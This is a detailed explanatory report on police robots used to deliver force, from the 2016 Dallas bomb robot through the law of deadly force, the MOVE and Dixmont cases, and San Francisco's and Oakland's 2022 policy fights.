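In January 2018 a Dallas County grand jury declined to charge the officers. Prosecutors put every police shooting before a grand jury, so the hearing did not mean that they suspected a crime. The district attorney, Faith Johnson (no relation to the gunman), announced the result and thanked the officers for their courage. Her statement, as KERA News quoted it, gave no reasons for the decision. The decision meant that nobody would stand trial, but it did not establish how police may use robots in future.

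The public had little evidence for judging the outcome. The department admitted in 2016 that it held body-camera footage and video from the robot, but asked the Texas attorney general for permission to withhold large parts of what 17 journalists had requested. It argued, among other things, that some of the information could be "embarrassing", according to Techdirt's *Dallas PD Asks Attorney General For Permission To Withhold 'Embarrassing' Documents* (2016). *Dallas Police Records on Robot Bomb* (Silverman, 2016) reports that a journalist who asked for the robot's video received only scanned incident reports.

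By the time the grand jury finished, police had also refused requests for autopsies, ballistic reports, emergency calls, surveillance video and transcripts of the negotiation, citing the investigation. Brown had by then retired and published a memoir, which he deliberately wrote without reading the investigative file. WFAA asked for the whole file in October 2018, and the attorney general ruled in the station's favour, but the department released few records for more than a year. After WFAA complained, the department released thousands of photographs and dozens of hours of video in 2021. WFAA's description of that release mentions body and dashboard cameras but not the robot's camera, which had the closest view of Johnson's last moments.

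### Which safeguards were there

The robot was under complete human control. Borchardt steered it, watched Johnson on its camera and pressed the detonator himself. The plan also went through a chain of command. Hertel questioned it hard, and Chief Brown had to approve it. But Hertel's objections, as Thompson reports them, concerned the safety of officers and the risk of escape, and Brown's one instruction concerned the building. Both men had already accepted that police would kill Johnson if they could. Neither is on record as asking how a lie about a telephone might affect the next negotiation.

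Nobody had approved the payload in advance. The city had bought the robot to handle bombs, and the general orders let officers use any available weapon once deadly force was justified. Without a policy on robots, officers were in practice permitted to use one this way. Outside review came only afterwards, from a grand jury that could decide whether to charge the officers but not whether the department should keep the tactic.

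A written policy might not have saved Johnson. Ezekiel Edwards of the American Civil Liberties Union told Gawker that departments with such robots needed rules, but Dallas seemed to him to be one of the extraordinary situations in which his organisation would accept a lethal robot. Charles Key, a retired Baltimore police lieutenant, called the bomb the only choice and expected other departments to use Dallas as their model. A policy based on their views would have let Brown go ahead. It could still have required him to confirm that the building was empty, use a tested detonator, and decide in advance whether officers may pass off a bomb as a phone. Only a ban on arming the robot would have forced the team back to the options it had rejected, including waiting longer.

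## When does the law allow police to kill by remote control?

US courts judge police killings under the Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Shooting a suspect counts as a seizure. The Supreme Court developed its test for whether force is reasonable in cases about guns, handcuffs and cars, and nothing in the test refers to robots.

*Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) began when an officer shot and killed an unarmed teenage burglary suspect to stop him from escaping. The Supreme Court ruled that police may not kill a fleeing felony suspect unless they have probable cause to believe that he threatens serious physical harm to an officer or to others. If a suspect threatens an officer with a weapon, or has probably committed a violent crime, police may use deadly force when it is necessary to prevent his escape, after a warning if one is feasible. The Third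 Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out these conditions in *In re City of Philadelphia Litigation* (1995), a ruling on a police bombing.

In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court held that all force police use in an arrest, deadly or not, must be objectively reasonable. Officers in that case had handcuffed a man and thrown him headfirst into a patrol car, but had not fired a gun. Judges weigh how serious the crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or fleeing. They disregard the actual officer's motives and take the view of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight and allowing for split-second decisions.

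That left some disagreement about how far back judges should look. In April 2016, ten weeks before the Dallas killing, an officer near Houston stopped a driver named Ashtian Barnes over suspected toll violations. When Barnes began to drive away, the officer jumped onto the car's doorsill, fired the first of two shots two seconds later, and killed him. Federal courts in Texas used a "moment-of-threat" rule, so they considered only those two seconds and ruled for the officer. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). The justices wrote that the final moment will often matter most, but that the inquiry "has no time limit" and earlier events can make the same act look more or less threatening. They did not decide whether an officer's role in creating the danger counts against him.

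### Whether the weapon matters

Some lawyers think using a robot doesn't change whether lethal force is legal. "The circumstances that justify lethal force justify lethal force in essentially every form," the law professor Seth Stoughton said after Dallas, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Future of Policing*. He doubted that the method of delivery was legally relevant. Dorf takes the same position, and it fits *Garner*, where the Court's conditions concern the suspect and the danger rather than the officer's weapon.

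In an interview reproduced in Stanford CIS's *Dallas Police's 'Bomb Robot' Raises Sticky Questions*, Elizabeth Joh said that the legal framework "assumes human decision-making about immediate human threats", and asked what is reasonable when the police are far away from the suspect. In *Policing Police Robots*, she explains that courts defer to officers partly because people make mistakes under stress and partly because officers fear for their lives. A machine feels neither stress nor fear, so Joh asks whether the law should let robots use force in fewer situations than it allows human officers. The law also values life above property, so if a robot is only property, it should not be allowed to hurt a person to save itself.

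Joh's point about stress applies better to an autonomous robot than to the Dallas robot, which an officer was steering during a gunfight. The point about fear is stronger, although *Garner* also lets police use deadly force to protect other people.

Stoughton and Dorf both start from cases where lethal force is already justified, but sending a robot can affect whether it is. A robot keeps officers out of danger and usually gives them minutes to think, which makes it harder for them to claim they had to decide in a split second. Its camera may also show them what the suspect is holding, which matters because under *Barnes* judges assess force on the facts the officer knew at the time.

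A bomb also differs from a bullet in that it can hurt people nobody aimed at. The Fourth Amendment protects those people less than it protects the target. The Third Circuit explained that a seizure requires "means intentionally applied". In police chase cases, that court had required people hurt without a seizure to show conduct that "shocks the conscience", which is harder to prove. If the Dallas blast had injured one of the two students hiding in the building, that student would probably have faced a similar test.

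### The bombing in Philadelphia

Judges had to apply these rules long before Dallas, to a bomb that police dropped from a helicopter. On 13 May 1985 Philadelphia police tried to arrest members of MOVE, a radical group that had fortified a rowhouse and built a bunker on its roof. Police fought a 90-minute gun battle with the group and failed to get tear gas through the walls. That evening the commander of the city's bomb squad dropped a satchel of explosives from a helicopter onto the roof to destroy the bunker and open a hole for the gas. When a fire started, the police and fire commissioners let it burn so that it would destroy the bunker. The fire killed eleven people, five of them children, and destroyed 61 houses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *City ordered to pay $1.5 million to plaintiffs in MOVE bombing* (1996).

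Three appeals judges considered the case in 1995 and reached three different conclusions. Judge Greenberg thought police had not seized anyone, because they were aiming at the bunker and not at the people in the house. For much the same reason, he thought the bomb was not deadly force. Judge Scirica found that police had seized the people inside and that a jury could reasonably call the force excessive. Judge Lewis considered the bomb deadly force "by any sensible standard", and unlawful, because police had the house surrounded and several hours had passed since anyone inside had fired.

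Greenberg's reasoning would help police who use robots to place explosives, since they can often say they were aiming at a door or a wall. But a blast can harm people beyond its target. Officers had heard children's voices in the basement that morning, and nobody could be certain the bunker was empty. Lewis's argument is stronger. Even the definition Greenberg quoted from a model criminal code covers force that a person knows will create a substantial risk of death.

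The claims against the city went to trial, and in June 1996 a jury found that the authorities had used excessive force and awarded $1.5 million. The trial judge had earlier ruled that the decision to drop the bomb was reasonable and had sent the decision to let the fire burn to a jury, so the verdict was not quite a finding against the bombing itself. But a commission appointed by the mayor concluded that dropping a bomb on an occupied rowhouse was "unconscionable".

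### Dallas, and Dallas with different facts

The Dallas killing probably passes the constitutional test on the facts as police understood them. Johnson had murdered five officers, was still armed, had said he wanted to kill more, and had refused for hours to surrender. All three *Graham* factors count against him.

The old Texas rule might have made the case harder for the police. When police killed Johnson, he was crouching in front of a robot and the officers had pulled back. Under *Barnes*, a court would also consider the murders and the threats, which help the police. But it would have to consider the time they spent planning and their chance to retreat behind concrete walls too.

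The lack of a warning weakens the police's case. Telling Johnson that a robot was bringing him a phone was close to the opposite of warning him. The police could answer that a real warning was not feasible, because Johnson might have shot the robot or charged. They could also argue that after a night of gunfire he hardly needed to be told that they might kill him.

If Johnson had been unarmed but the officers reasonably believed he had a gun, they might still have been immune from a lawsuit. According to CA3blog's *Third Circuit reverses denial of qualified immunity in car-chase-shooting appeal*, the court later granted immunity to officers who shot an unarmed man 16 to 18 times after a dangerous car chase, when they thought he was armed and would not surrender. The officers in Johnson's case could not have claimed such a belief if the robot's camera had shown them that he had no weapon.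 Killing a cornered man who police know is unarmed, and who has no other means of hurting anyone, would be very hard to defend under *Garner*.

Now suppose he had a rifle but was sealed in an empty wing with nobody in range. The *Garner* opinion includes a remark that nobody would argue for deadly force if police were sure of arresting the suspect later. Lewis relied on that remark in the MOVE case, and Greenberg answered that people who had fought a gun battle that morning might start shooting again at any moment. That risk is a good reason for officers to stay behind cover, but a much weaker reason to kill someone who cannot get out and cannot hit them from where he is.

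The case is hardest to judge if police could simply have waited. American courts do not generally require officers to choose the least harmful option, as long as the one they choose is reasonable. In the MOVE case, officials said they could not hold the neighbourhood overnight because it was dark and their officers were exhausted, and they feared the suspects would escape through tunnels. Judge Greenberg accepted this, while Judge Scirica would have left it to a jury. Judge Lewis suggested floodlights and fresh officers, thought the tunnels far-fetched, and was willing to count even an "indefinite standoff" among the lawful options. So the answer may depend on which judge hears the case. Since *Barnes*, courts can no longer ignore the hours in which police might have waited, but the Supreme Court has not said what to do if police created the danger through impatience.

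### The stricter standard in human rights law

International human rights law gives more weight than American law does to whether police could have waited. A United Nations crime congress adopted the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials in 1990. Human rights lawyers treat them as the main statement of what the right to life requires of police, though they are not a treaty and American courts do not decide cases by them.

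Under the principles, police should try non-violent means first, and any force they use must be proportionate to the seriousness of the offence and to their lawful aim. They may fire at a person to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or in a few related situations, such as arresting someone who poses such a danger and resists. Even then, less extreme means must be insufficient. Intentional killing must also be "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

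The principles refer to firearms, but it would be strange to hold a bomb to a lower standard. Police who detonate a pound of plastic explosive beside a man intend to kill him. Dallas police would therefore have had to show that they had no other way to protect life, which is harder than showing that they acted reasonably. They might have succeeded, given the plasterboard walls and their fear that Johnson would charge. But the threat would not have been imminent if he was contained with nobody in range, and killing him would have been avoidable if police could safely have waited him out.

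Under the principles, governments should also give police shields, helmets and bulletproof vehicles, so that they have less need for weapons of any kind. A robot sent in ahead of officers protects them much as a shield does, so by the same reasoning, a department that buys a robot should have fewer lawful occasions to kill.

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, applied human rights law to new police weapons in *Human Rights and the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems (AWS) During Domestic Law Enforcement* (2016). He argued that police have a duty to protect the public that soldiers do not, and that human rights law demands more personal judgement from whoever uses force than the law of war does. He concluded that weapons without meaningful human control should not be used in policing, because they threaten both the right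 to life and human dignity.

Heyns thought technology can increase what a person is able to do if that person keeps meaningful control, so he did not reject every weapon with some automation. But he thought more control should bring a higher standard of responsibility. This comes close to Joh's suggestion that robots should have less latitude than frightened officers. Applied to Dallas, this standard would give an officer who watches a suspect on a screen from behind cover less excuse for a mistake than one who turns a corner and faces an armed suspect.

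### The house in Dixmont

A standoff in Dixmont, Maine, two years after Dallas resembled the altered versions of the Dallas case more than the actual one. Bangor Daily News' *The aftermath of Maine police exploding a man's house* (2018) reconstructs it from police reports. Michael Grendell, 61, seemed to be having a mental health crisis. A neighbour and close friend told police that Grendell had shot at him the previous evening. The friend had waited a day to call because he feared police would shoot Grendell.

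State police surrounded the house on 28 June 2018 and spent the night trying to talk to Grendell. At 5:15 the next morning they drove an armoured vehicle up to the house and smashed a window with a pole to see in. Grendell began to shoot, firing occasional rounds for about four hours. He hit nobody, but police could not tell which part of the house he was shooting from. They decided to bring down a wall with an explosive charge, and sent a robot to a window with the charge in its claw. Grendell shot the robot. Police detonated the charge anyway, and the whole house collapsed.

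He climbed out of the rubble with a baseball bat, then dropped it and picked up a rifle. Police said he ignored orders to put the rifle down. They shot him in the face and torso, but he survived.

The police had decided to try to place the charge inside the house, to reduce the danger to officers, when they did not know where Grendell was. It is hard to see how that could be anything but deadly force, even if the police could say, as in Philadelphia, that they were aiming at part of a building. The newspaper's list of officers who used deadly force includes the sergeant who set off the charge and two troopers.

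It is less clear whether the police needed to use the explosives. Grendell was a real danger, there were other homes within walking distance, and the head of the state police called the explosives a last resort. But the shooting that led the police to use them started only when they broke the window. The Supreme Court declined to rule on that kind of fact in *Barnes*. In Maine, the attorney general investigates whether police were justified in using deadly force, but not whether they could have avoided it. As of August 2018, the office had reviewed police shootings for 28 years and had never found one unjustified.

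Grendell sued 18 members of the state police and one member of the attorney general's office, and asked the court to bar police from ever bombing or shooting another citizen, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Police blew up his house and shot him* (2019). He argued that police had failed to wait for a negotiator trained in mental health crises and had no proper warrant to use a bomb, iNFOnews reported. He sought $120 million. The case settled in November 2020 for $400,000, the most Maine law allows in such claims, and his share after legal costs would have been about $250,000, according to the Bangor Daily News (2022). Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the police had been entitled to blow up his house.

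### Who can be held liable

People who sue American police over excessive force usually do so under Section 1983, a federal civil rights law that lets them sue anyone who took part in the decision. In the MOVE cases, the defendants included the mayor who approved the bomb, the officer who built it and the officer who dropped it. In Dallas, the equivalents would have been Chief Brown, the breachers, and Borchardt, who drove the robot. Joh asks whether the blame for a robot's mistakes should fall on its manufacturer, its software engineer or its operator. That is hard to answer for an autonomous robot, but when a robot is teleoperated, a person always triggers the weapon.

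Those people have a strong defence called qualified immunity. Officials do not have to pay damages unless they violated a "clearly established" right that a reasonable official would have known about. Existing law must have made it apparent that the act was unlawful, though the victim need not find an earlier case with identical facts. If competent officers could have disagreed about whether the act was lawful, the official is immune. Officers often receive immunity even for ordinary shootings. In October 2018, a few months after Dixmont, the federal appeals court that covers Maine upheld immunity for a state trooper who had shot and killed an armed civilian, according to Justia's *Conlogue v. Hamilton* (2018).

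The immunity defence is stronger when the method is new, because fewer earlier rulings have addressed it. In the MOVE appeal, Greenberg and Scirica held that every individual official was immune from the federal claims, since no earlier ruling was close enough. The closest anyone had found came from Arkansas, where officers had put diesel fuel and tear gas into a roof vent of a fugitive's hiding place and set it on fire. The judge in that case had also found no clearly established law against burning a fugitive out. Lewis thought the grant of immunity was far too generous. *Garner* had been decided 48 days before the bomb fell, and in his view it already covered deadly force against people who were surrounded and could not escape.

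Immunity does not cover acts so obviously wrong that no precedent is necessary. Otherwise an official could escape liability for an outrageous act because nobody had done it before. Greenberg accepted this principle but did not think it applied to dropping explosives on a house with children in it.

Cities cannot claim qualified immunity, and they have to pay if their own policy, or a decision by an official with final authority, caused the violation. Brown may therefore have exposed Dallas to more legal risk than himself by approving the bomb, depending on how much authority the city had given him. Philadelphia bore most of the cost of the MOVE bombing. It paid $2.5 million over the children's deaths, and Human Rights Watch's *Shielded from Justice* records another $1 million in January 1997 for the estates of two men. The 1996 jury also ordered the former police and fire commissioners to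 pay $1 a week each in punitive damages for eleven years, but a judge threw out the verdict against them that August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *MOVE through the years*.

Criminal charges are even rarer. A Philadelphia grand jury spent two years considering whether to charge the city's top officials, according to West Philadelphia Collaborative History. The grand jury called the affair "an epic of governmental incompetence", but the only person prosecutors ever charged was Ramona Africa, who had escaped the burning house. She served seven years for riot and conspiracy.

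A department that kills someone with a robot in future could argue that no court has clearly forbidden it. That would be hard to combine with Stoughton's argument that a bomb on a robot is legally just another way of delivering lethal force. If he is right, police have had a rule for when they may use it since *Garner* in 1985, and the robot is not new enough to excuse anyone who ignores that rule. Lawyers can plead both arguments, and the MOVE officials won on the ground that their tactic was new. But that was in 1995, before Dallas and Dixmont made the use of robots to deliver bombs widely known to police.

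## Why did San Francisco approve deadly police robots and reverse itself a week later?

In 2022, with no standoff in progress, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's eleven-member legislature, voted on whether police could use robots to kill, as Dallas police had done without a vote. A new state law required the board's approval for police to keep using their robots, and the department wanted the option of killing with them. Eight supervisors agreed on 29 November, but five of them changed sides a week later, after protests and a lot of hostile publicity.

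### A law about equipment

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 481* (2021), or AB 481, requires police to get approval from an elected body, such as a city council, to acquire or use what the law calls military equipment. The law's list starts with remote-controlled ground and air vehicles and also includes armoured vehicles, explosive breaching tools, tear gas and assault rifles. The bill passed 48 to 25 in the Assembly and 24 to 11 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA AB481* (2021).

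The police must write a policy covering what each item is for, what it costs and what training its users need, and post it online at least 30 days before any public hearing. The elected body may approve the policy only if it finds that the equipment has no reasonable alternative and that the policy will protect the public's safety and civil rights. Every year the police must report on how they used the equipment, hold a public meeting and return for another vote. For equipment they already owned, departments had to start this process by 1 May 2022. If the elected body had not approved a policy within 180 days of its submission, the department had to stop using the equipment until it did.

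Two of the law's provisions would have mattered in Dallas. Police need fresh approval to use equipment "for a purpose, in a manner, or by a person not previously approved", which directly restricts role drift. They also need approval to borrow equipment, so a California SWAT team could not lawfully borrow a robot from the ATF unless the city agreed first.

But AB 481 contains no rule on whether a robot may hurt anyone. David Chiu, who wrote the bill and had become San Francisco's city attorney by the time of the vote, said he "certainly didn't contemplate" killer robots while the bill was going through (Har and Lauer, 2022, *Police can now legally use killer robots and they’ve already deployed them*).

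### How a ban turned into a permission

The San Francisco police had 17 ground robots, 12 of which worked. Supervisor Aaron Peskin told Mission Local (2022) that the police's first draft policy did not mention robots using lethal force. Peskin chaired the three-member Rules Committee, which examined the draft over several weeks, and he added a sentence: "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person."

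A week later the police crossed that sentence out in red and replaced it with one that allowed deadly force by robot when the risk to life was imminent and would "outweigh any other force option available to SFPD". This wording is hard to make sense of, because a risk to life can't outweigh a force option. Peskin and the rest of the committee accepted it anyway. Peskin said the department had persuaded him that lethal force might sometimes be the only option. That is true of policing in general, but it doesn't show that a robot has to deliver the force.

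The full board tightened the wording on 29 November. Officers now had to have tried other kinds of force or de-escalation without success, "or conclude that they will not be able to subdue the threat" after considering the alternatives. Only the chief, the assistant chief of operations or the deputy chief of special operations could authorise deadly force. (The crossed-out text in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022) refers only to danger to the public. The EFF and the local press quoted a version that also covered danger to officers.)

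As the EFF pointed out, the word "or" meant that police did not have to try anything else first. Supervisor Hillary Ronen proposed an amendment that would have required them to, but the board rejected it. The board's record shows that a motion failed 5 to 6 that day. The motion's subject is not listed, but it was probably Ronen's amendment.

The Dallas killing would probably have met these conditions, since the SWAT team had rejected its alternatives and the chief had approved the bomb. San Francisco's wording did establish who could authorise deadly force, but it did not require officers to give a warning, check for bystanders, or wait if they had contained the suspect. The ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco’s Killer Robot Debate*, written in the voice of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, similarly criticises police policies across the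 state for tending to establish who may authorise a weapon without addressing whether police should use it at all.

### What the police wanted

The San Francisco Police Department said it had no plans to put guns on robots. *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) describes a robot carrying an explosive charge to breach a building with a violent or armed person inside. The charge would "incapacitate or disorient" that person, and the department acknowledged it could also kill.

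Assistant Chief David Lazar told the board that trained officers would control the robots, which were not autonomous. According to the SF Independent Journal, he gave the 2017 Las Vegas shooting as an example of when police might need one. After the reversal, Chief William Scott said the choice was between a robot with a lethal option and "sending an officer in on a suicide mission" (Symon, 2022, *SF Board of Supervisors Reverses Ruling On Police Using Robots*).

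The Las Vegas shooting was the best example the police offered, because a gunman whom officers have cornered in a room may keep killing people outside it. That gunman was in a hotel room, and Supervisor Dean Preston replied that setting off a bomb in a hotel would probably be a bad idea. The robots are also slow. Oakland's police robots have top speeds of roughly 2 to 3.5 miles per hour, and their operators need time to fit the attachments. Dallas police had hours, but in a mass shooting a bomb robot could easily arrive after the killing had stopped.

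Police also mentioned suicide bombers, and the EFF answered that the robot's explosive might set off the bomber's. Mark Lomax, a former director of the National Tactical Officers Association, an organisation for SWAT officers, told Har and Lauer that there were often better options than robots because a bomb can hurt bystanders and damage buildings. He thought many departments in populated cities would find the risk too high. His doubts deserve more weight than a campaigner's because of his background.

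*In reversal, San Francisco bans police from using robots with lethal force* (Crowe, 2022) reports that some supporters argued robots could reduce killing, because officers often use deadly force when they fear for their own lives. That may be a good reason to send in a robot with a camera, but it doesn't justify arming the robot with a bomb.

### What the opponents feared

Ronen told the board that "the tool begs to be used", and that operating a robot from a distance takes away the emotional impact of killing somebody. Preston was shocked that the city was considering this two years after the protests over George Floyd's murder by a Minneapolis police officer. He said San Francisco police were 12 times more likely to use force against Black residents than white ones. Tifanei Moyer, a civil-rights lawyer, called the proposal a debate over executing citizens "without a trial, jury, or judge".

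Moyer's objection applies equally to a police rifle, and Preston's figure covers every kind of force, so neither shows what a robot would add. Ronen's argument is specifically about robots, but the city's history counts somewhat against it. The department had owned robots for more than a decade without using one to attack anybody, although nobody had formally told officers before that they could.

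The tone of the debate irritated supporters on the board. Rafael Mandelman said that some of the civil-liberties groups seemed "just anti-police". Matt Dorsey did not want San Francisco to adopt a restriction that other big cities lacked.

### The votes

The board passed the policy by 8 votes to 3, with Preston, Ronen and board president Shamann Walton against. A San Francisco ordinance needs two votes, so opponents had a week before the second. On Monday 5 December, more than 100 people protested outside City Hall, according to a statement from Preston's office, *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course*. Fortune's *San Francisco bans killer robots week after authorizing deadly force* (2022) reported that some carried signs reading "We all saw that movie… No Killer Robots". The BBC and El País covered the story, and the podcaster Joe Rogan mocked the policy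 on Instagram.

Preston also complained that the police had posted the proposed policy only three days before a hearing, when AB 481 requires 30 days. His office called this a potential violation of state law. The procedural complaint let supervisors change their votes without saying they had been wrong about robots.

The board's record shows two votes on 6 December, so two news reports that give different results are both correct. The Associated Press' *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022) reported a unanimous vote, while Wynkoop's *Killer Police Robots Won’t Be Coming to SF After All* reported a vote of 8 to 3.

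| Date (2022) | What the board voted on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November | Policy allowing deadly force by robot as a last resort | Passed 8–3 |
| 6 December | Amendment replacing that permission with a ban | Passed 8–3 |
| 6 December | The whole equipment policy, including the ban | Passed 11–0 |
| 13 December | Final passage | Passed 10–1 |

Dorsey, Mandelman and Catherine Stefani voted against the ban. All three then voted for the equipment policy that contained it. Without that policy, the department could have lost the use of its equipment. Only Dorsey opposed the policy's final passage.

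The five who switched were Peskin, Connie Chan, Gordon Mar, Myrna Melgar and Ahsha Safai. Chan, Mar and Melgar had also voted for the motion that failed by one vote on 29 November. If that was Ronen's amendment, they already wanted a stricter rule, so their views changed less than their votes did. Mar said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with his first vote and with the precedent it set for cities less committed to police accountability.

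KQED's *Breed defends new policy letting SFPD deploy robots that use lethal force* reports that Chan had explained her first vote by saying state law required supervisors to approve the equipment. The police did need the board's approval to keep their robots in service, but under AB 481 the board could approve the robots and still forbid killing with them, as it did a week later.

San Francisco Bay View's *SFPD’s killer robots are off the table for now* quoted an opponent of the policy who thought that some supervisors objected on principle, while others had merely noticed how many people were angry. That seems likely.

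### Oakland and the live shotgun round

Oakland, across the bay, had already debated this with much less publicity. Its police owned an Andros Mark V-A1, the model that Dallas used, and a disrupter that could be mounted on it. The Intercept's *Oakland Cops Hope to Arm Robots With Lethal Shotguns* (2022) describes an online meeting on 21 September, where a civilian subcommittee of the city's Police Commission was reviewing the department's equipment under AB 481. Lieutenant Omar Daza-Quiroz said officers took care to load the disrupter with blank shotgun shells. Jennifer Tu, a subcommittee member from the American Friends Service Committee, asked what would happen if they loaded a live one.

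"Yeah, physically a live round can go in," Daza-Quiroz answered, and it would fire like a shotgun. Another member asked whether the department planned to do that. He said no, but then began describing situations in which it might. Officers had never tried loading a live round because they were afraid of breaking the $3,000 attachment. When Tu asked for a written ban, Daza-Quiroz refused, "because what if we need it for some situation later on?" A colleague cited Dallas, where officers had not expected to deliver a bomb by robot either.

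The department favoured wording that would have allowed lethal robots in "high-risk, high-threat" events. Tu objected that nobody had defined those terms, and when The Intercept asked Daza-Quiroz for a definition, he replied that such incidents "can vary in scope and nature". After some weeks the two sides agreed to prohibit offensive use of robots against people, except to deliver pepper spray. Tu suspected that the police agreed mainly because they were about to miss the AB 481 deadline and risked losing all their robots. Daza-Quiroz said the department would keep looking into lethal options.

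The resulting rules are more specific than San Francisco's. The Oakland Police Department's *Departmental General Order I-26* (undated copy) prohibits officers from loading the disrupter with a live round or using it as force on a person. They also may not use the robot's arm as force, though they may poke somebody with it to get their attention. They may fit only the attachments that the order describes, which do not include a bomb. The order covers only robots that a person directly controls, so a partly autonomous robot would need separate rules.

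### San Francisco's ban since 2022

On 6 December the board also duplicated the file so that the Rules Committee could reconsider when, if ever, robots might use deadly force. Nothing seems to have come of it. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026) mentions only one equipment policy that the board has approved since, for drones. In June 2026 the supervisors, including Dorsey and Mandelman, voted 11 to 0 to renew the department's permission, and the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Resolution No. 390-26* (2026) still relied on the ordinance from December 2022.

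The ban is a single sentence in the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy*: "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." Peskin's original sentence would have prohibited all force against people, but the one that became law does not prohibit less-lethal force, such as gas or pepper spray.

Explosives are a harder case. In its 2022 statement, the department classed a robot's breaching charge as an "intermediate" force option that would move up a level if someone was seriously injured or died. Officers could therefore argue that a charge meant only to stun someone is not deadly force until it kills them. That argument should fail under California's definition of deadly force, which depends on the risk rather than the result. But the equipment policy leaves two gaps that one more sentence could have closed. It still permits explosive breaching against barricaded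 suspects without saying whether a robot may place the charge, and it lists two robot-mounted disrupters alongside the breaching tools without Oakland's rule against live rounds.

Enforcement is mostly internal. The chief may suspend an officer for up to ten days for breaking the policy, and the Police Commission handles heavier penalties. The city does not owe damages under the ordinance to people hurt by a violation of it, although they could still bring an ordinary excessive-force claim.

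So far nobody has had to test any of this. In 2025 police used their small throwable robots seven times, to find suspects during searches and other high-risk operations, and used their other robots only for training. Lazar had told the board in 2022 that "we use the robots every day". Police flew drones about 1,122 times in the first eight months of 2025.

### How much the law did by itself

AB 481 deserves a good deal of credit for the ban. Without it, San Francisco's police would not have had to write a robot policy for the city to vote on. In its article on the ACLU of Northern California's site, the American Friends Service Committee argues that the ban would not exist without the law, and this is probably true.

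But the same law applied to more than 500 police and sheriff's departments. Har and Lauer found that by December 2022, only those in San Francisco and Oakland had publicly discussed armed robots as part of the process. John Lindsay-Poland, who was monitoring the law for the American Friends Service Committee, told them that many approved policies were vague about armed robots and that some departments might assume they had permission to use them. San Francisco would have ended up with a similarly vague policy if Peskin had not changed the first draft. His attempt to ban robots from using force led the police to write down what they wanted, which gave the public something to object to.

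The hearings did not stop the proposal either. The Rules Committee considered it six times, then recommended wording that allowed police to kill, and the board passed a version of it. What changed the result was the reaction during the week between votes. Oakland reached a stricter rule before most people had heard about the dispute, with the help of a sceptic on the subcommittee who asked an obvious question and a deadline that the police could not afford to miss. Publicity is one way to get a careful decision, but it isn't the only way. (The legislature later passed a statewide restriction on armed robots, AB 2681, which the governor vetoed.)

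Public interest faded quickly in San Francisco. Preston told 48 Hills (2024) that the annual review required by AB 481 did not take place in 2023. According to another statement from his office, *New report reveals plans for SFPD military gear spending spree*, the department missed its January 2024 deadline and posted the report that June without telling the board. In the report, the department disclosed that it was "exploring" robot dogs. The existing policy covers only equipment acquired before 2022. In its *SFPD response to Supervisor Preston AB 481 inquiry* (2024), the department accepted that any type of equipment outside the approved policy should have its own policy and vote. Supervisors would therefore have to decide again whether a robot dog could use force.

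The department has since held the public meetings that the law requires, including two in February 2026, one online and one in person. Nobody offered feedback at either, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *AB 481 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

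## Have police robots moved toward using force since Dallas?

San Francisco's ban covers only one city. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, and very few of them have debated armed robots in public. Evidence about the rest of the country comes mainly from incidents unusual enough to make the news.

Police had already used robots to apply force before Dallas in 2016, so later uses of force are not necessarily role drift. In Albuquerque, police had used a robot to gas a motel room with a man inside, and another robot with a gas canister would not prove much. It would be drift if police used gas this way more often or against less dangerous people, or if they used a robot bought for bombs or searches to strike, pin, shock or shoot somebody. A second deliberate killing would be the clearest sign of drift.

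Evidence against a drift toward force would include departments owning suitable robots for years without arming them, and robots ending standoffs by removing the reason to shoot.

The term also misses cases in which police buy a robot in order to use force with it and a city council openly approves the purchase. The robot never departs from its purpose, but police robots as a group still move toward force. Much of what happened in 2026 is of this kind.

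### Ground robots from 2016 to 2024

Two months after Dallas, Los Angeles County deputies used another Andros robot to disarm a man suspected of attempted murder and robbery. He had hidden with a shotgun behind dirt, leaves and fencing in the desert. In the seventh hour of the standoff, deputies distracted him with a loudspeaker and low helicopter passes while the robot came up behind him. According to Gizmodo's *Police Robot Grabs Gun From Suspect in LA, Ending Standoff*, the gun was lying next to his feet. The robot took it to the SWAT team, then went back and pulled away the fence wire. The man looked up, saw that his gun was gone, and surrendered.

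The robot touched only a gun and some wire, and nobody used lethal or less-lethal force. This was technically role drift, since deputies mostly used the $300,000 machine for jobs like bomb disposal, but the drift was away from force. It is probably the decade's best example of a robot making a shooting less likely.

However, police in Dixmont, Maine, used a robot to deliver deadly force in 2018, setting off an explosion that the man survived.

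A 2021 siege in Levelland, Texas, is harder to classify. A gunman had shot several officers and shut himself in a bathroom. KTTZ (2021), a public radio station, reported that police used "robots and gas" to bring him out. This was less-lethal force against a person if a robot released the gas, but an ordinary search if the robot only carried a camera while officers fired the gas.

Other departments showed less interest in force. When Los Angeles police wanted to accept a donated robot dog, they insisted that it would never carry any weapon, according to Audacy's *LA City Council to vote on LAPD 'robot dog' donation*. The promise is weak evidence, but a department that planned to arm its robot would have had good reason not to make it. New York put a 400-pound patrol robot with cameras and a help button in the Times Square subway station for half of 2023. According to Governing's *The Rising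 Call for Regulating Police Robots*, observers complained that it rarely left its charging pad, and the city did not bring it back.

The clearest case of a ground robot drifting toward the use of force comes from Lubbock, Texas. In 2024 a man in a motel room shot at police, and a police sniper shot and wounded him, according to the local radio station KFYO. Officers then borrowed the regional bomb squad's robot. The man threw a sheet over it, but the robot got free and its operator released tear gas into the room. When the man escaped through the window and dropped to the ground, the operator drove the robot on top of him, according to The Nightly's *Police robot outsmarts suspect and runs him over during standoff in Texas*. The robot pinned him until the SWAT team moved in.

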